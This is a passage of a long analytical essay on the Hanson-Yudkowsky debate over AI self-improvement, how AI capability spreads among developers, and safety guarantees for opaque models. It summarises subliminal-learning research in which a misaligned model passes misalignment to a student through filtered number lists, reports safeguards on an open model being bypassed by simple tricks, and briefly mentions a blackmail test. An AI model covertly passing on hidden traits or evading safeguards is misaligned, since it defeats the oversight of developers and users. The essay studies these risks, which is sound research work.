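The three projects look similar for the first few months, and then they diverge. With λ = 0.5, the number of researchers that the hardware can run rises by 5,000 every year, so the percentage growth rate falls. With λ = 1, growth is exponential. With λ = 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into two years. This can't literally happen, but the project would keep accelerating until it reached some limit that the equation leaves out.

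Ten times as much hardware would cut every time in the table to a tenth. With λ = 0.5, the first doubling would then take about a month and the second about six weeks. After a year the ems would be six times as efficient, compared with 1.5 times on the original hardware. Progress would be fast, even though each doubling would still take longer than the one before.

Shulman argued that the leading project could get this hardware. A government could give it a large share of the country's server farms, enough, he thought, to run millions of ems at normal human speed. Until then, a few thousand people of mixed ability would have been making good progress, so he expected a far larger and better workforce to make ems several times more efficient, even if research became harder. He thought steady exponential growth was unlikely, because it would need exactly the right relation between research and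 efficiency. With less favourable returns, self-improvement would become extremely slow. He expected ten times the hardware to cause an immediate explosion. In the version with a fixed λ, extra hardware can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, though a very fast start might be enough for the project's purposes.

The equation has no term for understanding, so if the starting workforce and hardware are fixed, opacity affects the speed of improvement only through λ. Researchers who can't tell why their ems work might waste most of their effort on changes that don't help, which would make λ low, but λ could still be high if trial and error worked well enough. Hanson in effect expected λ to be high while there was waste to remove and low afterwards. Yudkowsky expected understanding to accumulate and raise λ again.

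The model makes research look easier to speed up than it probably is. It assumes that a million researchers do a hundred times as much useful work as 10,000, although many of them would have the same ideas or be waiting for the same result. It also assumes that the project can use all its hardware to run researchers, but they would need some of it for experiments. Adding researchers also would not shorten a test of whether an em stays sane for a subjective year, because the em has to run for that whole subjective year.

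### Blind improvement

Natural selection improved brains for hundreds of millions of years without anyone understanding how they worked, and people could do something similar with ems. They would copy an em many times, alter each copy slightly at random, give all the copies the same tests, and start the next round from the best one.

Testing random changes to brain emulations, or ems, and keeping the best could work even if nearly every change did harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a random change lowers an em's test score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Of a thousand altered copies, about 977 would do worse than the original. The best would typically do about 1.2 points better, and the testers wouldn't have to know why. If each test took a subjective month and the ems ran at a thousand times human speed, a round of testing would take about 44 minutes.

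The actual numbers could be far less favourable. A test might reward luck, and random changes to a brain might damage it so reliably that even the best of a thousand copies was worse than the original. The procedure would also be cruel, since it would produce many damaged minds. The selected em might have different values too. A change that makes someone better at solving problems could also make her care less about other people, and the test would measure only the problem-solving.

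Training a neural network is also blind improvement, but it is much more efficient than selection. Selection yields one score for each candidate, so the testers learn that a copy did well but not which of its changes helped. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust every weight. Neither method requires engineers to know what the weights do, but with a gradient they can improve billions of them at once.

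Making networks larger doesn't require any more understanding of how they work inside. By the scaling formula from Hoffmann's team, with its original constants, a model with ten times as many weights as Chinchilla, trained on ten times as much text, would have a loss of about 1.81, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. That would remove about half of the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid, but it would take about a hundred times as much computation. The returns diminish, but an organisation with enough money can buy them with fairly little uncertainty about what it will get, whereas Engelbart couldn't buy insights that way.

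The small-innovations view led Hanson to expect slow progress in AI. He told Gizmodo that experts typically thought their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration, and he concluded that machines would need two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. He may have been right that a capable mind needs a vast number of tricks. But his forecast assumed that people would keep adding tricks at about the same rate, and training let computers learn them from data.

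### One big change and many small ones

Engineers have also found better ways of training networks, and the record of these improvements directly tests the small-innovations view. One study estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later examined where this reduction came from.

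They began by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern network and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave a total of 21.7, but the savings overlapped. When the team tested the changes together, including the move from an older type of network, the total saving was a factor of 7.9, which left nearly all of the 22,000 unexplained.

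The team then compared designs at different sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of modern language models, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. In small networks trained to a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so most of it had not shown up in experiments on small networks.

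Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to training runs of the size used in 2023 and estimated how much each change had contributed. The shares below are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply.

| Change | Reduction in computation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
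| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Hoffmann's team recommended a better balance between model size and training data, and used it for Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less smooth than people usually assume, with long periods of small refinements and an occasional change of architecture that matters a great deal.

This looks bad for Hanson, since one change accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total, but it is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformers in the experiments had about 29 million weights, and Chinchilla had over two thousand times as many. The team's total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and a long tail of small innovations might make up part of the difference. The team didn't run experiments on better data, and its study leaves out more recent methods such as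 training models to reason at length before they answer. Some small changes hardly affect efficiency but make training less likely to fail, and a large run might be impossible without them. Engineers could therefore spend most of their time on small improvements, as Hanson would expect, even if most of the measured gain came from a single large change.

The Transformer is a bigger problem for the idea that a lack of understanding keeps progress slow. Hanson and Yudkowsky both tended to connect big gains with deep insight. The Transformer was an improvement by a factor of about 77 even at the scale of 2017, yet its inventors didn't need a theory of intelligence or any idea of what a large trained Transformer would contain. They had a good idea about how information should flow through a network, which is a kind of insight, but the trained networks were as opaque as before.

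### The need for more computing power

If the best ideas only pay off in large networks, researchers need a lot of computing power to benefit from them, and often just to notice them. The computation used in notable training runs grew about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain why algorithms seemed to improve so regularly. They estimate that at small scales, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in total over the period, less than hardware did.

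They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Some recent Transformers save computation by using only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger networks of this type appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but it is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at both the beginning and the end. A researcher estimating λ could therefore find exponential growth in efficiency in a field where people had stopped having new ideas.

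A shortage of training computation could limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms increase an AI's ability only if there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, automated researchers might invent far better algorithms in a month, but most of the benefit would come only after new data centres were built.

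The same work also gives a reason to doubt that this limit is permanent. Engineers may have found methods that work best at large scales because they were building ever larger systems. With a fixed amount of hardware, they or their AIs might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers with small budgets already do. The historical record can't settle this, because the leading developers never had to stop scaling up.

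### AI that speeds up AI research

Shulman's feedback loop no longer needs ems, because AI developers now use their own models to help design and train the next ones. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a detailed attempt to measure the effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

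METR concluded that the models' ability at well-specified tasks was probably improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The calculation uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

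A company can speed up its research by hiring more people or buying more computers, as well as by using AI. METR thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR is right, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because faster employees still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

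The result surprised Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was less than 4%. They now all expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term roughly to mean AIs that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world.

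The forecasters' prediction doesn't depend entirely on progress continuing to accelerate. When they extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, the forecast date for that point was the end of 2027. Using Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028, although people may overestimate this. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures from their earlier model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters also couldn't say with much confidence why their model had been so wrong.

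The systems helping with this research are trained networks, and nobody can explain in detail how they do it. Progress has evidently sped up anyway. This is strong evidence that people don't have to understand a mind before it can help build a better one.

It is weaker evidence about whether the acceleration will continue. In Shulman's equation, research can grow faster in percentage terms either because λ is greater than 1 or because the project keeps adding hardware. Anthropic's models may simply have become good enough to be useful, which would speed up research once but not guarantee a further increase. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical that AI will rapidly improve itself.

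*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights another of METR's conclusions, that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If research were getting much harder, as Hanson expected, some sign of it should probably have appeared by now. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that even people who had seen this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

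## Whether capability spreads to many builders

METR measured acceleration at one company, and a company can speed up without pulling away from its rivals. Hanson made a separate argument about how far ahead a leader could get, in the same 2008 post that predicted big early savings on ems. That argument depends mostly on how projects compete and very little on what anyone understands about brains.

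### Why Hanson expected short leads

Hanson supposed that an attempt with a 1% chance of producing an em would one day cost less than a billion dollars. Dozens of groups would then try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. Once one group had a sane, cooperative em, the news would bring enormous investment to its competitors. If there were many ways to emulate a brain, most competitors would have to retool before they could copy the winner. Hanson couldn't imagine that many ways, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

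Hanson also expected different teams to lead at different stages. The first team to make a faithful em might not be the first to sell one, and another might be the first to make them cheap. Information would leak throughout. He thought humans got so far ahead of other animals mainly because human innovations could hardly leak to them. People could learn farming by spying on their neighbours, which chimpanzees couldn't do, and farmers' leads over one another were far smaller.

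A year could still be a long time for ems running a thousand times faster than humans.

Shulman replied that once an em engineer costs less than a human one, the leading project could staff itself with millions of copies of its best people and would no longer have to hire outsiders or cooperate with competitors. The copies would at first all want the same thing, so they might also leak less. Shulman pointed out that organisations such as Google and the hedge fund Renaissance commonly keep some technical secrets for at least a few months, and that militaries have kept many for much longer when the people involved supported their aims. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it was better at keeping them from the Nazis, whom the scientists opposed.

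Hanson thought this was an economic confusion. If a project uses an em for its own research, it gives up the rent it could have charged someone else, so its own ems aren't cheap labour. Rivals with good prospects could also raise money and buy research. Shulman answered that as long as only the leader knows how to make cheap ems, its research money goes much further than anyone else's, which gives it a reason to delay selling ems.

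The disagreement is largely about whether the leader sells its best minds. If it does, its rivals can hire them and Hanson's argument works fairly well. If it keeps them for its own research, Shulman's works better.

### Thoughts in different languages

Yudkowsky had another reason to expect a large lead in AI. He noticed that in 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program, and researchers started again from raw data because every program had a different design. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would have trouble sharing knowledge. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, and their thoughts would effectively be "written in a different language". Improvements to an AI's own code would be just as hard to pass on, so an AI that improved itself would keep most of the benefit.

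Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. Once a standard emerges, people can share improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share.

### A scorecard from 2023

Fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review on the forum LessWrong, scored the predictions in their debate that events had tested. Each score depended on whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

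| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, but it counts for little |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
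| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power matters a great deal | Hanson |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall. One commenter suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still disagree about whether it came true.

The verdict on Cyc is even safer now, since no leading model depends on Cyc. Hanson admired Cyc because he thought AI needed vast knowledge, and in 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. A commenter on the review objected that, on Hanson's view of intelligence, deep learning shouldn't have worked at all. The objection seems fair, and the scorecard gives it too little weight. Hanson was right that AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. But he didn't expect a computer to absorb it from ordinary text,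 which was a bigger mistake than admiring Cyc.

The reviewer counted Yudkowsky's success on brain emulations as weak evidence because both men had admitted to great uncertainty about dates. It is no longer in doubt that deep learning came first, since trained networks now help design their successors, while the best emulations reproduce only some of a fly's reflexes.

Commenters disagreed most about sharing. The reviewer cited as evidence that nearly everyone had settled on neural networks, mostly Transformers, and that engineers routinely reuse part of one network inside another. Engineers can also average the weights of two networks and get a sensible mixture of both. Critics answered that averaging works only if the networks have a common origin, such as two versions of one model that different people have fine-tuned. Engineers can't transfer a fact between two separately trained language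 models by exchanging weights, and companies mostly train new models from scratch. Other commenters pointed out that hobbyists were already transferring abilities from GPT-4 to smaller models by training them on text GPT-4 had generated.

Judging by the language models of 2026, both sides were partly right. Yudkowsky was right that each separately trained network has its own internal language, but wrong to think this would stop knowledge from spreading, because language models can also produce English.

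Hanson did better than Yudkowsky on whether improvements would be shared. The reviewer observed that a better Transformer would help with speech, images and text alike, which is still true. But Yudkowsky was mainly discussing an AI that rewrites its own code, and one commenter thought the reviewer had misunderstood him. Secrecy may keep improvements local for a while, though incompatible designs haven't. For example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it might help other developers.

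Yudkowsky's estimate of the computing power that AI needs looks worst. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. The reviewer replied that the computation used in training runs had doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, and that this growth was nearly always what improved the results. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing two imagined cases, one where people in 2008 received modern chips and one where they received only modern research papers. The commenter thought the papers alone would have led to a lot of progress. However, Gundlach and colleagues have since found that most of the Transformer's advantage appears only in large networks, so researchers with 2008 computers would have seen only a small part of it. Another commenter correctly noted that running a trained model takes far less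 computing power than training one, but the leading models still need much more than a desktop.

### Copying what nobody can read

Hanson's argument from leaks would apply to any technology, whether or not its makers understood it. In some ways, opacity makes a technology easier to copy, or at least no harder.

A team can follow a training recipe without a theory of why it works. Hoffmann and colleagues published a good ratio of training text to weights, and other companies could use it at once. A rival needs competent engineers, chips, data and a description of what worked. If progress had depended on a deep theory of intelligence, a rival would have had to find people who could understand and extend that theory.

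Opacity can also make training recipes harder to copy. Nobody can derive the best mixture of training data from first principles, so a company has to find it by expensive trial and error, and a rival that doesn't know the mixture has to repeat the work. Developers seem to regard this knowledge as valuable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models whose weights anyone can download, and none came with the full recipe for its data.

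The finished weights are much easier to copy. At one byte each, a trillion weights would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Someone who downloads them gets all of the model's capabilities without being able to tell how the weights produce them. Models whose weights are released for download are called open-weight models. Companies that keep their weights private usually let customers use the model over the internet.

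Access to a model's answers can be enough to copy some of its capability. In a process called distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need to know how either model works. The second model may also pick up things that the developer never sees in the answers.

### An owl hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any answer that wasn't a list of numbers in the right format and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data never mentioned owls. Numbers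 from a model without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

The team also had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write numbers. This version had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code, as in the experiments by Betley's team. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary models.

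The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It also disappeared when the student was given the numbers in its instructions rather than trained on them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, which the team attributed to their shared starting weights.

A little algebra explains why the common starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, evaluated at the starting weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

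ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a positive number that depends on the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and moves towards it whenever their outputs differ at all. This holds whatever the questions were about, including lists of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail. The algebra covers one small step and doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will come across.

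Cloud and colleagues found the same thing in a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs unrelated to digits. A student network trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise could then recognise more than half the digits in a standard test, provided both networks had started from the same weights.

Yudkowsky's remark about different languages fits these results surprisingly well, since the numbers transmit information only between closely related models. But many models are closely related, because developers often build on the same few open-weight models. A developer who trains one model on text from another built on the same base model could pass on a flaw without anybody noticing.

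### How far behind the followers are

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly capability spreads. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, compared models on a combined score from four tests. In 2023, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, well behind the 75.7 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 had 94.1, almost level with the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which had come out that May.

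*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

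Other measures give somewhat longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, with closed models able to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a larger gap in computer security, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

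The measured lag of open models behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers of open models may be training, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wrote *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), thinks closed models tend to be more useful than open models with similar scores. He expects closed developers to pull ahead in training models directly on users' feedback because they have the users.

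Even 8 to 10 months is shorter than the roughly one-year lead Hanson thought plausible for ems. He was guessing about a different technology, but his picture of a leader with several competitors close behind describes AI in 2026 well.

### Computing power and unreleased models

Developers don't have equal resources, however. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. It also gives estimates, marked as speculative, for two closed models from 2025: 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 (about 11 times as many) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (about 86 times as many). If reaching the frontier required training on this scale, very few organisations could do it.

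On Epoch's index of ability, though, the three models scored 148, 150 and 147, with heavily overlapping margins of error. Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after the other two, so its developers had newer methods and could see what had already worked. A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. This favours Hanson, but it only shows that followers can reach the leader's earlier level with less computing power. A developer that wants to be first may still need more.

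The lags also compare open models with closed models that customers can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it three months after the release, the true lag would be six months.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it generally, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. A rival therefore couldn't simply buy access to it. This is closer to Shulman's scenario than to Hanson's, especially now that models speed up research inside the companies that make them. If that speedup keeps growing, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does today, even if models still looked close in public rankings.

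### Why capability has spread

Opacity doesn't explain much of the spread so far. The leading models are all opaque in much the same way, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and Ergo was 175 days behind. The difference must come from something else, such as money, staff or the decision to release the weights. Engineers understand the physics of computer chips very well, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. People understand laptop software because they wrote it, and it spreads as easily as a file of weights.

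Capability more likely spread for fairly ordinary reasons. Researchers published the Transformer and the early scaling formulas. Engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Most developers can buy or rent similar chips, and the leaders sell access to models whose answers can help train competing models. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributes. Opacity mainly removes an obstacle, since a company doesn't need to understand a network to train, copy or distil one. If developers stopped publishing and governments restricted chips, capability might become concentrated again without anyone understanding the models any better.

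### More builders and more chances of failure

Spreading capability among many builders offers some protection against a single system or company taking over, because others have systems nearly as capable. It does less to prevent accidents and misuse. If each builder has an independent 2% chance of releasing something disastrous, the chance that at least one of *n* builders does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten builders and 64% for fifty. The 2% is invented, and a disaster might be easier to contain if many others had comparable systems. But safety depends more on the least careful builder as the number of builders grows.

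Cybersecurity provides a real example. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other researchers have also found the model dangerous. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

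Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, and outsiders can study an open-weight model in ways that a company might not allow with a closed one. Defenders also used the delay before GLM-5.3 appeared to fix software, and a shorter gap between leaders and followers would leave them less time to do so.

Having many builders would be safer if they made different mistakes, because one company's model could then be used to catch another's errors. Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that their mistakes will differ. If fifty companies fine-tune the same open-weight model and train on one another's outputs, their products could share a flaw that none of the companies can detect.

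## The safety that an understood design was meant to give

If engineers could work out from a model's structure what it would do, they could look for a shared flaw directly instead of hoping that another company's model would catch it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length work, Yudkowsky tried to describe the design features and mental architecture that would make an AI benevolent. He assumed that people would choose those features, but developers have not built AI that way. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that after years of failing to understand intelligence, the field progressed by finding ways to "grow" AIs. They compare AI to alchemy but think that a chemistry of AI is possible in principle.

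### What a "chemistry" of AI would buy

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) retold a famous story in which Army researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. They kept back half their photographs for testing, and the network classified all of those correctly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but neural networks do make this kind of mistake. More test photographs from the same days would not have exposed it. Someone who could interpret the network might have noticed that it was measuring brightness.

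Testing is a slow way to gain confidence even when conditions stay the same. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024) suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has about a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. For 95% confidence, testers would need about three million miles without a failure. They would also have to assume that driving conditions stay the same, although people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

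Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better steel presumably helped too, but the theory let engineers calculate what load a bridge would carry before building it, which they could not do reliably from experience with other bridges.

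As with the double pendulum, people can understand a system without being able to predict everything it does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the hand-coded program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't have predicted its moves without doing the same enormous search, but they knew what every part of the code was for, so they could be sure that it would look for strong legal moves and do nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of a car's differential. A mechanic's model predicts exactly how the gears turn while they mesh properly, but not what happens once the teeth wear down. The mechanic knows this limit, which nobody could learn from a list of passed tests.

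Faults are also easier to find in a system like Deep Blue. If it made a bad move, a programmer could trace it to a particular rule and correct that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a language model, the machinery behind one behaviour may occur in a thousand places. Developers usually respond to bad behaviour with more training, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude on dilemmas like the blackmail test, but this may remove only the symptom.

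### Goals that survive a rewrite

Yudkowsky also wanted an understood design so that an AI's goals would survive when it rewrote itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that machines smart enough to improve themselves would go on to find still more improvements. An AI that does this might rewrite itself thousands of times. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that they would survive 5,000 rewrites would be less than 1% (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

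People often object that an AI able to edit its own code could simply delete any good goals it started with. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky answers that having the ability to do something is different from wanting to do it. He wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. The same reasoning applies to an AI that chooses between possible rewrites *r* by their expected value according to its present goals:

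choose the *r* that maximises E[U | r]

Here U measures how well the future satisfies the AI's current goals. Suppose the AI wants to cure patients. One rewrite would let it cure 150 a day instead of 100. Another would make it far cleverer but interested only in chess, so it would cure none. The AI rejects the second rewrite because it still judges both by the number of cures.

An AI could still make a mistake about what a rewrite of itself would do. To guard against this, Yudkowsky suggested borrowing a method from chip design. Manufacturers can't issue a patch for a flawed chip with 155 million transistors, so engineers sometimes prove that the design is correct. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a complicated program fills in the details, and a simple program checks the result. He noted that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, and that an AI might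 check its own rewrites in a similar way. He offered this only as a sketch.

The sketch is harder to complete than it looks because a system of logic is limited in what it can prove about itself. Suppose an AI will accept a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same system of logic, the AI has to prove that its own system never proves anything false. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove even its own consistency. The AI could accept a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

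With trained networks, the difficulty arises before any proof can be attempted, because nobody can write down a large network's goals precisely enough to state the theorem that its successor shares them.

### A guarantee around an opaque machine

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework, guaranteed safe AI, that aims to provide safety guarantees without requiring anyone to understand the AI itself. The framework does not specify how developers build the AI. It adds three other components, which people do have to understand.

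| Component | Takes in | Puts out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The situation and something the AI might do | What would happen as a result, and how uncertain that is | It leaves out a cause, or is accurate only in familiar conditions |
| Safety specification | The predicted effects | Whether they are acceptable, for example whether the risk of serious harm is below a set limit | It omits a kind of harm, or measures a poor substitute for harm |
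| Verifier | The AI or its proposed output, the world model and the specification | A proof that the output meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't | It contains a bug, or can't find a proof for an action that is in fact safe |

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI proposes a sequence. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification limits how dangerous a product may be. The verifier tries to show that the sequence stays below that limit, and the machine makes it only if the verifier succeeds. Whether the AI is brilliant, careless or malicious, a dangerous sequence shouldn't get through if the other components are sound and the AI can't bypass them.

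Much depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it may be easier to understand than the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But someone with a perfect knowledge of physics still couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. People are harder still to model, so the team proposes listing a range of things a person might do and requiring a proof that covers all of them. The range allows for not knowing what a person will do, but if it includes everything people really do, the verifier may be unable to approve anything useful.

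A proof about the model is also only as good as the model. In the team's simplest example, the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. If a plan of *n* steps is safe according to the model, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model's error rate per step, ε, is one in a thousand, a hundred-step plan has a guarantee of about 90% and a thousand-step plan has a guarantee of about 37%. Guaranteeing a thousand steps at 99.9% would require an error rate of about one in a million per step.

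Critics might say that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires that sufficiently accurate models of the world be possible. This answers the claim that accurate models can't exist, but it doesn't show that people could audit one. The accurate model might be another vast network, and then the component meant to protect engineers from an opaque AI would itself be opaque.

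### Where the programme stands in 2026

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has committed £59 million to it. The original plan was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". The plan changed because general AI models improved faster than he had expected. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills.

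Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, explains in her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and has turned to making society more resilient, starting with computer security. On its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA adds that fast progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. ARIA therefore dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, and is spending £22 million on eight security projects. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

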